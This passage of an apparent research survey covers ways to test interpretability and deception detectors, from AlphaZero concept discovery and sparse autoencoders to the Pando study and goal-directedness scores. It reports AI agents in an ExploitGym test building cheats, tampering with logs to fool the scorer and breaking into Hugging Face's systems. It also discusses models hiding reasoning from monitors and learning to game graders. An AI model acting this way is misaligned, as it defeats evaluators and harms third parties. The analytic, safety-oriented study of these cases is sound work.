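Schut and colleagues often needed only about 10 examples for pieces, and 10 to 25 for the strategic themes, to find a vector nearly as accurate as one found with all the data. Needing so few labels reduces the cost of hiring grandmasters, but measuring a detector's accuracy takes more labels than fitting it. On 25 test positions, a detector that matches the experts' labels 90% of the time could easily score anything from 80% to 100%.

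### Naming a feature after finding it

Experts can also label features after a method has found them. Poupart (2024) took this approach with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries in a long list of features. Poupart's list had 2,048 features, of which about 73 were active at a time.

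The contrastive version trains on pairs of positions that follow from the same starting position, one from the best line and one from a worse line. It divides the features into a common group $c$ and a distinguishing group $d$, and adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1 \,\right]$$

Plus marks the better line and minus the worse one. The first term pushes the common features to take the same values on both lines. The second term multiplies each distinguishing feature's values on the two lines, so it penalises features that are active on both. This should leave in $d$ only what makes one plan better than the other.

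The features come without names. To name one, Poupart looked at the boards that activated it most strongly, and suggested that one feature had to do with protecting pieces and another with rook threats. On one board for the rook-threat feature, a black rook could move to a highlighted square and give check. On another, a white rook could take a knight. Poupart describes these features and boards as cherry-picked and words the names cautiously.

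The procedure can't show that the names are right, because they come from looking at the detector's own output. A feature might be inactive on most rook threats, or weakly active on hundreds of boards without one, and its strongest examples would look the same. Poupart also found a feature that mostly responded to a single corner square, a1. White has a rook there at the start of the game, so someone who saw only a few strong examples could have named that feature after rooks too. The distinguishing features also may not capture plans. A probe that used them to tell better lines from worse ones had an F1 score of only 0.566, compared with 0.537 for the common features, which were supposed to be the same on both lines. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms.

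A better test would first settle the feature's name and written definition. New judges would then label a mix of boards on which the feature is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, without knowing which is which. Their labels would be independent of the detector, and the tester could count both misses and false alarms.

Explanations after the fact are also hard to refute. Schut and colleagues built a graph of statistical links between AlphaZero's newly found concepts and human ones. One new concept had a positive link to "space" in one direction and a negative link in the other. They took the first to mean that AlphaZero's plans increase space, and the second to mean that space is easier to increase when a player has little of it. Both explanations are sensible, but it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the label "space". Their teaching experiments support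 the graph more strongly, because a network trained on one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones.

### Three sources of labels for deception

With language models, the experts are often the researchers who design the test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. This team and several others relied on fictional scenarios because it is hard to get a language model to deceive in its usual persona, as Smith and colleagues explain. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

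The transcript shows that the tip arrived, that the bot traded, and that it denied having the tip. To call the denial strategic deception, the researcher also has to judge whether the model was trying to mislead anyone real, and the elaborate persona makes that uncertain. A probe that separates the denials from the admissions has matched the part of the label that a reader can verify. Its score doesn't show that it would respond to a model deceiving its developers for reasons of its own.

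Language models can also do the labelling, which makes it possible to grade thousands of transcripts. Before relying on such a grader, a tester can compare it with a program on a question that a program can answer. Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop role-playing, then checked whether it went back to its real identity. A language-model grader and a simple search for the word "Google" gave nearly identical results. This supports using the grader for questions about identity, but there is no equivalent search for intent. Running the same grader twice wouldn't check its judgments of intent either, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

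Training can also teach a model to exploit a grader's weaknesses. Smith and colleagues warn that if a developer rewards a model for answers that a grader approves, the model may learn to look convincing to that grader. The grader's labels would then be least reliable for that model.

The third source is the model's chain of thought. When a model writes that it will hide something from the user and then does so, the label is generally unambiguous. Smith and colleagues regard such labels as sound for the models available in 2025, because those models struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing out their reasoning. The most sophisticated cases the researchers knew of all involved written plans.

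They object that this method labels every case of unwritten deception as benign. A probe that has learned to recognise the language of scheming would get a perfect score, while a better detector that also caught unwritten deception would appear to raise false alarms. No test that uses only these labels can rank the better detector higher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the evidence that deceptive models write down their plans, since researchers may be unable to recognise the deceptive models that don't.

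They expect the gap to matter more as models improve. Future models may be able to reason more before they write anything, encode their reasoning so that a monitor can't read it, or reason without natural language.

### Attributing a motive after an incident

Investigators of a real incident have to supply labels for a scenario they did not design. In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Redwood Research published the same report, so the two publications count as one joint judgment.

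The accounts describe the agents' motive at different levels. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked, whereas earlier public accounts had assumed that they were looking for answers to the test. A reader responding to a personal post by Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that influencing the evaluator had become a useful way to do so.

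Most of these descriptions are compatible. An agent might study the scorer to get a cheat accepted, and want the cheat accepted to complete the task. But a goal detector's score would depend on which description the tester treated as correct. A verdict of "it wants the answers" would contradict the motive that noze reports, while "it wants to pass the test" would fit every account but explain little about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. As with the mouse and the cheese, the tester has to choose the level of description before scoring the detector.

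The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. In a post reproduced by The Code/X Archive, a writer who appears to be one of the investigators claims a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of that reasoning, including whether the agents knew that their actions were unwanted. That can support a conclusion about the incident as a whole, but scoring a detector requires a label for each transcript, and the agents may have had different aims. The team also used AI systems in the review, and had no strong reason to think that those systems would sabotage it. Spoofed transcripts are a more definite problem. They made up 7% of the transcripts examined, according to noze, and would need to be removed before anyone labelled motives from the rest.

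### When the labels share an error

Even careful judges make mistakes, and a detector's score depends on whether it makes the same ones. Suppose that judges label 1,000 answers as honest or deceptive and get 200 wrong because they treat every technically true but misleading answer as honest. A detector that makes the same 200 mistakes and no others would score 100% against their labels, while a perfect detector would score 80%.

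For labels with two values, the general rule is

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e - d + 2b$$

where $e$ is the share of cases the judges get wrong, $d$ the share the detector gets wrong, and $b$ the share they both get wrong. Cases in $b$ count as agreement, because when there are only two possible labels, two wrong answers are the same answer.

| Detector | Truly correct | Both wrong | Measured agreement |
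|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Makes its own errors, unrelated to the judges' | 80% | 4% | 68% |
| Makes the judges' errors | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The last two detectors are equally accurate, yet their scores differ by 32 points. If the judges' errors are unrelated to the detectors' errors, they lower every detector's expected score but leave the better detector ahead, as long as the judges are right more than half the time. A worse detector can score higher than a better one if it makes the same errors as the judges.

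Kappa does not reveal this, because judges who all make the same mistake agree perfectly with one another. Testing on held-out cases does not reveal it either when the same judges label them. A probe trained on those judges' labels is trained to reproduce their systematic mistakes, so the worst row of the table is a realistic outcome for a probe that fits its training data well. Chain-of-thought labels contain a systematic error of this kind whenever a model deceives without writing down a plan.

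Testers can reduce the risk of shared errors by using judges who are likely to make different mistakes, and by including some cases that a program can settle. They can also send cases to a second panel that doesn't know the first verdicts. These should include cases on which the detector and the first judges agreed, because any mistakes they share will be among them. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe differed most from Stockfish, which could reveal disagreements between the two but not mistakes they shared.

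Even perfect labels would not show what the network computes, because a probe that matches them may have found something that merely accompanies the concept, just as "truth" probes may track the prescribed answer. McGrath and colleagues point out that many chess concepts remain entangled even when a tester changes the board. For example, moving a pinned queen out of danger exposes its king to check, so two concepts change at once. High agreement with experts is therefore good evidence that a detector applies a word as those experts do, on cases like the ones they labelled. Showing that the system represents or pursues what the word describes requires evidence that doesn't come from the labels.

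## Testing whether a concept can be taught

If a vector in a chess network represents a real idea, the positions that exemplify it should have something in common, so a player who studies some of them should play the others better. A tester can check this without naming the idea or asking anyone to label positions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; the journal version of their 2023 preprint) bases its search for unfamiliar concepts on this test. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it contains information useful for some task and nothing irrelevant.

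### Finding candidate vectors

The search began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, taken from the program's own games. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 60% against the weaker. Ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training should matter most in these positions.

From each position, AlphaZero's tree search supplies the line of play it prefers and several lines it rates lower. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations of one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ the activations at the same depth in a poorer line that branches off at move $j$. The method then looks for a vector $v$ that solves

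$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

where $T$ is the length of the line and $\tilde{T}$, usually $T-5$, is the latest branching point. The constraints require the preferred line to score at least as high as each poorer line at every step. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, enforces "nothing irrelevant" in the same way as the penalty on a probe's weights. A vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so a working version also needs to require a positive margin between the lines.

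The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. Schut and colleagues skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them was arbitrary.

Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. A few lines of play impose far fewer constraints than a layer has activations, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them, even if the plan isn't based on any idea. That vector may also fit only one position.

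### Prototypes and a student

The next step is to find other positions that fit the same vector. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's search on a large set of positions and kept those in which the preferred line scored at least as high on the vector as a poorer line at every step. They call these positions prototypes. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack an exposed king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board.

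A suitable student has to understand chess without knowing the concept. Schut and colleagues took their students from AlphaZero's own training history, using saved copies of the network from earlier stages. For each concept they measured how often an earlier copy, the student $s$, preferred the same move as the finished network, the teacher $t$:

$$\text{overlap}(\pi_s, \pi_t) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max \pi_s(x) = \arg\max \pi_t(x)\right]$$

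Here $\pi(x)$ is a network's policy in position $x$, and the bracket is 1 when the two top moves match. They chose the latest copy that agreed with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

They then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the student to minimise

$$\text{loss}(\pi_s) = \sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \text{KL}\left(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\right)$$

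where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's move probabilities are from the teacher's. Finally, they counted how often the student now matched the teacher's top move on the test set. The student had never seen those positions, so it could not have memorised the answers.

A weak player who copies a much stronger one will probably improve whatever positions they study. Schut and colleagues therefore trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games and tested both kinds of student on both kinds of position:

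| Student's training material | Score on new prototypes | Score on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of the concept | $A$ | $B$ |
| Random positions | $C$ | $D$ |

Students trained on prototypes did better in both columns. $A$ exceeds $C$, as expected if the vector represents something a student can learn. But $B$ also exceeds $D$, so the prototypes were better material for learning chess in general, perhaps because they contain more instructive moves. The evidence for a specific concept is how much the first advantage exceeds the second, $(A - C) - (B - D)$. A tester should report that difference with its uncertainty, because $A - C$ alone would also be large for a collection of good but unrelated puzzles.

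Another useful control is to train students on the prototypes of a different concept. Schut and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found that students improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. This result is better evidence of specific learning than the comparison with random positions, because the same process selected both sets of test positions.

After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level on the concept that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of AlphaZero's ordinary self-play.

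### The teachability and novelty filters

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this figure to their rule for choosing a student, so some of the rejected vectors may represent concepts that earlier copies had already learned too well to serve as students, rather than concepts that students failed to learn.

A second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they did not appear new to humans. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. When a filter keeps so few candidates, some may have passed by luck, so a tester should retest them on prototypes not used in the selection.

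To measure novelty, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with games by grandmasters. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions along which the activations varied, $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^h$ for the human ones. The novelty score of a vector $v$ is

$$\min_{\beta} \left\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \right\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \left\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \right\rVert^2$$

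Each term is the error left after rebuilding $v$ as well as possible from $k$ directions. A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild $v$ better. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested.

They concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more independent directions than human games did. In layer 19, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions, and the same number of positions from human games produced 7,857. The difference is about 5%, and it does not come from more varied boards, since the raw inputs had almost the same number of independent directions.

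This procedure shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but not that grandmasters don't know the idea. They may understand a plan and still avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent, or they may seldom reach positions that call for it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues next tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, could learn the surviving concepts. In phase 1, each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random, and the grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept.

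| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 rather than the printed 7 of 15, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

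In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provokes Black's h-pawn into advancing one square, and then retreats to e3. The detour prepares a queen sacrifice several moves later that works only because the pawn has moved, though it looks like a small positional gain. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept in phase 1 and two of the four in phase 3.

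The total improved by 22 percentage points, but how strong this evidence is depends on what counts as one observation. The table below gives the probability of a result at least this uneven, in either direction, if the lessons had no effect:

| Unit of analysis | Result | Probability under no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 103 separate answers | 25% correct, then 47% | 0.02 |
| 13 concepts | 8 up, 2 down, 3 unchanged | 0.11 |
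| 4 players | All 4 up | 0.125 |

The calculation for separate answers treats the 103 answers as independent. Under that assumption, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 40 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because answers from the same player or about the same concept are likely to resemble each other. The rows for concepts and players use only the direction of each change, not its size. A t-test on the sizes of the four players' gains gives a p-value of 0.045 if the misprinted last score is read as 7 of 15 and 0.058 if it is read as 7 of 16, so whether the result meets the conventional threshold of 0.05 depends on how the misprint is read.

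Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But in their data, scores rose for eight concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those counts, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain could still be real, but the estimate is much less precise than they report.

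Results for a single concept are even less reliable. Suppose a lesson doubles a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%. With four puzzles in each phase, that player would still show no improvement about a third of the time. Even if the grandmasters had learned all 13 concepts this well, four or five would have appeared unlearned, and five did. If the lessons had taught them nothing, four or five of the 13 scores would still have risen by luck.

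In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues describe a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn. The concept had passed the teachability filter, so an earlier copy of AlphaZero had been able to learn from its prototypes. The grandmaster may have failed by chance, or because the grandmaster studied only a few puzzles while the network passed through its training set dozens of times. The prototypes may also share a pattern that AlphaZero's network encodes but that a person can't pick out from the board. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that grandmasters can learn this concept from a few examples, but it provides little evidence about whether AlphaZero has the concept.

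"Correct" in this study means AlphaZero's move. The 2023 version adds that a right move with wrong reasoning counted as incorrect. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but it required someone to judge the grandmasters' explanations, and a judge who knew which phase an answer came from could have been more lenient with the later ones. The scores also don't show whether the grandmasters got better at chess or at predicting AlphaZero. The two often coincide, but a grandmaster who has seen AlphaZero make a dozen surprising moves may start looking for surprising moves.

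Schut and colleagues acknowledge that such priming may explain part of the improvement, but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept. Its main weakness is that it had no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without a lesson in between, or who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, as some of the network students did. Practice, priming and chance differences in difficulty between the puzzle sets could all have contributed to the gain.

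The study could have included a control without recruiting more grandmasters. Each player could have attempted phase 1 puzzles for four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions for two of them, and then attempted new puzzles for all four. Practice and priming should raise scores on all four concepts about equally. Only a larger gain on the two studied concepts would suggest that the player had learned them.

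### Predicting a language model from selected cases

For language models, the learner's task can be to predict what the model will do. Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning systems have long used such tests, which they call tests of simulatability. They count an explanation as good if it helps somebody predict the system's outputs.

Suppose a deception detector has selected ten transcripts from a large collection. The tester gives them to a learner, either a person or another language model, and asks it to predict how the model that produced them will respond to new prompts. A second learner gets ten random transcripts, and a third gets ten selected using a meaningless direction in the activations. All three predict responses to the same prompts. The three sets should contain the same mix of honest and dishonest answers, or a learner could benefit just from seeing more of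 the rarer kind. If the detector's selection helps only on prompts similar to its own examples, the detector has found a narrow pattern. If the selection helps equally on all prompts, the transcripts may just be more informative than average.

A detector can also give a reading of each case, such as a list of the internal features that were active. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readings help a learner. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The prompt gives ten facts, such as the level of oversight, whether logging is on and how risky the action appears. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of these facts. For example, it might return yes only when oversight is low, logging is off and the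 estimated risk is above 70. The other scenarios are about buying a car and choosing a film.

Because Zhong and colleagues chose the rules, they knew which facts determined each decision. They kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of validation cases.

A learner may not need to look inside a model that will simply explain its rule when asked. Zhong and colleagues controlled for this by training a third of the models to give a true explanation after each answer, a third to give a false one that cited only irrelevant facts, and a third to give none. The test then had three steps:

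1. The learner, GPT-5.1, received ten random inputs with the model's answers, and in most conditions a reading from one interpretability tool for each input.
2. It wrote down the rule that it thought the model was following.
3. GPT-4.1 applied the written rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was the share of the model's answers that it predicted correctly.

The inputs and instructions were identical across tools. The figures below are average percentages of correct predictions, over 240 models in each column:

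| Learner's material | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

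Gradients measure how much a small change to each fact in the prompt would shift the model's preference between yes and no. Relevance patching refines the same idea. Circuit tracing follows chains of internal features from the input to the answer. The experimenters obtained an explanation by starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then letting the model continue.

When the model's explanations were true, reading them worked better than any tool. When they were false, learners who read them did slightly worse than learners with examples alone. Only the gradient methods helped in all three conditions. Relevance patching had a larger advantage with fewer examples, reaching about 10 percentage points with three examples when explanations were absent or false. *Pando* therefore warns that if a model also explains itself, a tester who forgot to ask for an explanation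 could credit a tool with information that was available anyway. *How to train your model organism* (2026) later ran the same protocol on retrained versions of the models.

### Separating the tool from the learner

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a reading can help. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's reading, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given material. Then

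$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much the reading reveals about the answer beyond what the other material already does. If the reading reveals nothing more, the best possible predictor gains nothing from it.

Real learners are not the best possible predictors, which makes a gain harder to interpret. One comparison method in *Pando* used no language model, but searched through decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. It had no access to the model's internals, yet it scored 78.5% in the false-explanation condition, almost the same as GPT-5.1 with relevance patching. The method had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a decision tree, but its score still shows that the ten examples contained information that GPT-5.1 had failed to extract by itself.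 Some of the gain from relevance patching could therefore have come from pointing GPT-5.1 to patterns already in the examples.

The written rules provide better evidence that relevance patching helps. Zhong and colleagues compared the facts that each written rule mentioned with the facts that the hidden rule used. Without explanations, GPT-5.1 achieved an F1 score of 78.4% with relevance patching and 61.6% with examples alone. The tree search, which made full use of the examples, achieved 68.0%. Relevance patching therefore helped GPT-5.1 find the right facts, and to do so more accurately than the tree search.

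Much of that information did not show up in the accuracy of the final predictions. With the most complex rules, relevance patching raised the F1 score from 34.0% to 56.7% but prediction accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Such a rule has 15 decision points, and a learner that knows which four facts matter still has to work out how they combine and where the cut-offs are. A tester who looked only at the predictions would have greatly underestimated the tool.

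Sparse autoencoder features failed for a different reason. Without using a learner, Zhong and colleagues checked whether the readings gave higher scores to facts in the hidden rule than to other facts. In the car-buying scenario, the gradient methods had an AUROC above 0.79, while the autoencoder readings were at about 0.5, no better than guessing, so they lacked information that a more capable learner could have used. An AI research agent also spent about 25 hours trying to improve the learner. It found no new source of information among the readings it tried and improved on relevance patching by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

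These results all come from a 2-billion-parameter model with simple rules and labelled inputs. Zhong and colleagues argue that if a tool fails under such favourable conditions, it is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That is reasonable for tools meant to reveal how a model makes decisions, but a tool that fails here could still be useful for another purpose, such as detecting that a model is playing a role.

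### What a successful lesson leaves open

A concept can be taught even if its description is wrong. The grandmaster's score would have been the same with a different description or with none. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre as using tactics to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit a great deal of good chess. In another puzzle for the same concept, White plays a quiet queen move to d2 to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common.

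The model that gives wrong answers to users named Alice presents the same problem. Suppose a detector labelled "intent to deceive" selected the conversations with Alice. A learner who studied them would soon predict the model's wrong answers almost perfectly, so the detector would pass the teachability test. But the learner would have learned only a rule about a name, which is not evidence that the model intends to deceive.

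A concept can also be teachable even if the system doesn't use it. For example, a vector might track how many of White's pieces stand near Black's king. That number rises during many successful attacks, so the vector would score those lines above slower ones and select attacking positions as its prototypes. A student who trained on AlphaZero's moves in those positions would get better at attacking, because the moves are good and the positions are similar. But AlphaZero might choose those moves for the threats they create, without using the number of pieces near the king. Testing whether AlphaZero uses the vector requires intervening on its activations, as with Othello-GPT.

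## Testing whether an attributed concept or goal predicts behaviour

A rule about Alice's name predicts the model's answers in its conversations with her as well as the label "intent to deceive" does. But the label should also predict what the model does in new situations. Suppose Alice says that she will believe the opposite of whatever the model tells her. A model that wanted her to hold a false belief should start giving right answers, while a model with a trained reflex should keep giving wrong ones. Testers can therefore judge an attributed goal or concept by whether such predictions hold.

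### The intentional stance and its two unknowns

Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. An observer works out what a system probably believes and wants, then expects it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true. Dennett's interpretive view of belief depends on such predictions, which he contrasts with predictions from physical laws or from knowledge of how a system was designed. Someone playing a strong chess program can't trace its calculations at the board, but can safely expect it to take an undefended queen. Programmers do much the same with language models. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a user concludes that Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using a different software tool, and plans to correct the prompt.

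Inferring belief and desire from an action is harder, because different pairs of belief and desire can explain the same action equally well. A mouse that turns left may want cheese and believe that the cheese is on the left, or it may want to avoid cheese and believe that the cheese is on the right.

Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what a real mouse wants. Smith and colleagues compare an obvious guess about a language model, that it wants to reduce its training error, to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Maximising fitness may describe the process that shaped the animal, but the animal doesn't think about it.

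A tester can make the problem easier by fixing one of the unknowns. If the mouse can plainly smell where the cheese is, its belief is not in doubt, so its choices are evidence about what it wants. This is one reason to study goals in small artificial worlds where the system has all the relevant information.

### A score for how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the intentional stance to define a numerical measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

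The tester first writes the goal as a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. Assuming that the system always picks the best option would be too strict, because even a determined mouse makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the pattern of choices that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. For a single choice $d$ in situation $s$, this gives

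$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)}$$

where $\beta$ represents competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and at high values the system nearly always picks the best option. If $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour and there are $n$ options, the score for one choice is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

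For a series of choices, the terms are added up. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

Suppose that cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, that getting it is worth $+1$ and missing it $-1$, and that a mouse takes the cheese side in 90% of its choices. The best-fitting $\beta$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, which predicts the cheese side with a probability of 0.9. The score is then

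$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.33 + 0.69 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats per choice}$$

A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues work through the example of a mouse that takes the cheese 80% of the time, which scores 0.19. A mouse that takes it 10% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that takes it 90% of the time, because $\beta$ can be negative and reliable avoidance is as predictable as reliable pursuit.

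Now suppose that the cheese has always been in a corner, while the other side was open floor. "Go to the corner" predicts exactly the same choices as "get the cheese", so it also scores 0.37, and a thousand more trials of the same kind would not change that. The tester has to separate the two, for example by putting the cheese in the corner on a random half of the trials:

| Mouse's behaviour | Goal being scored | Cheese always in the corner | Cheese in the corner half the time |
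|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cheese 90% of the time | Cheese | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Follows the cheese 90% of the time | Corner | 0.37 | 0 |
| Follows the corner 90% of the time | Cheese | 0.37 | 0 |
| Follows the corner 90% of the time | Corner | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Moving the cheese out of the corner on every trial would not work, because a mouse that followed the cheese would then avoid the corner 90% of the time. The corner goal would again score 0.37, with a negative $\beta$.

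A few trials can be enough to distinguish two fully specified hypotheses if the hypotheses predict different behaviour in those trials. Suppose one hypothesis is that the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, and the other is that it goes to the corner 90% of the time. If the cheese and the corner are on opposite sides and the mouse goes to the cheese, that choice is nine times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Three such choices in a row favour the first hypothesis by 729 to 1.

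### Separating rival goals

The same approach works for other systems:

1. List the attributed goal and its rivals, including outcomes that usually accompany it, fixed habits and simple obedience to an instruction.
2. Find situations where the rivals imply different behaviour, and where the system has the information and ability to act on any of them.
3. Write down each rival's prediction as a probability before running the test.
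4. Score all the rivals on the same trials, along with random guessing.

Writing the predictions in advance matters because people can reconcile a vague goal with almost any behaviour afterwards. A tester could check the accounts of why agents attacked Hugging Face by rerunning those agents in a sealed copy of the exam, with the answers easy to find. Agents that only wanted the answers should take them and stop, whereas agents that wanted to understand the scorer should keep examining it.

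Some rival goals can't be told apart without changing the system's environment. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the step scores at least as high as the outcome as a candidate goal. If a mouse can get food only by pressing a lever, its behaviour will fit "wants the lever pressed" at least as well as "wants food". To tell these goals apart, the tester would have to disconnect the lever, let the mouse discover this, and see whether it keeps pressing.

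Behaviour can also fit a narrower goal than the one that produced it. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the region from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of pursuing the goal. They also used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, and that function's score stayed high. The policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that covered only those squares predicted it better than the true one. To distinguish the two goals, a tester could block the nearest squares and see whether the agent went to another.

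The list of rivals also needs limits. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation perfectly fits the "goal" of performing those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model for goals defined over its own text would reveal little. Their measure is informative when the goal concerns an effect of the actions.

### Goal or ability

An agent may fail to behave as predicted because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

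$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's performance, $R_0$ is the performance of random choices, and $R_c^*$ is the best performance possible with the model's abilities $c$. For example, if random choices produce a tower 15 cm tall, full use of the model's abilities would produce one 17 cm tall, and the model builds one 16.2 cm tall, its score is 0.6. A weak model can score 1 by using its abilities fully, and a score above 1 means the tester has underestimated those abilities.

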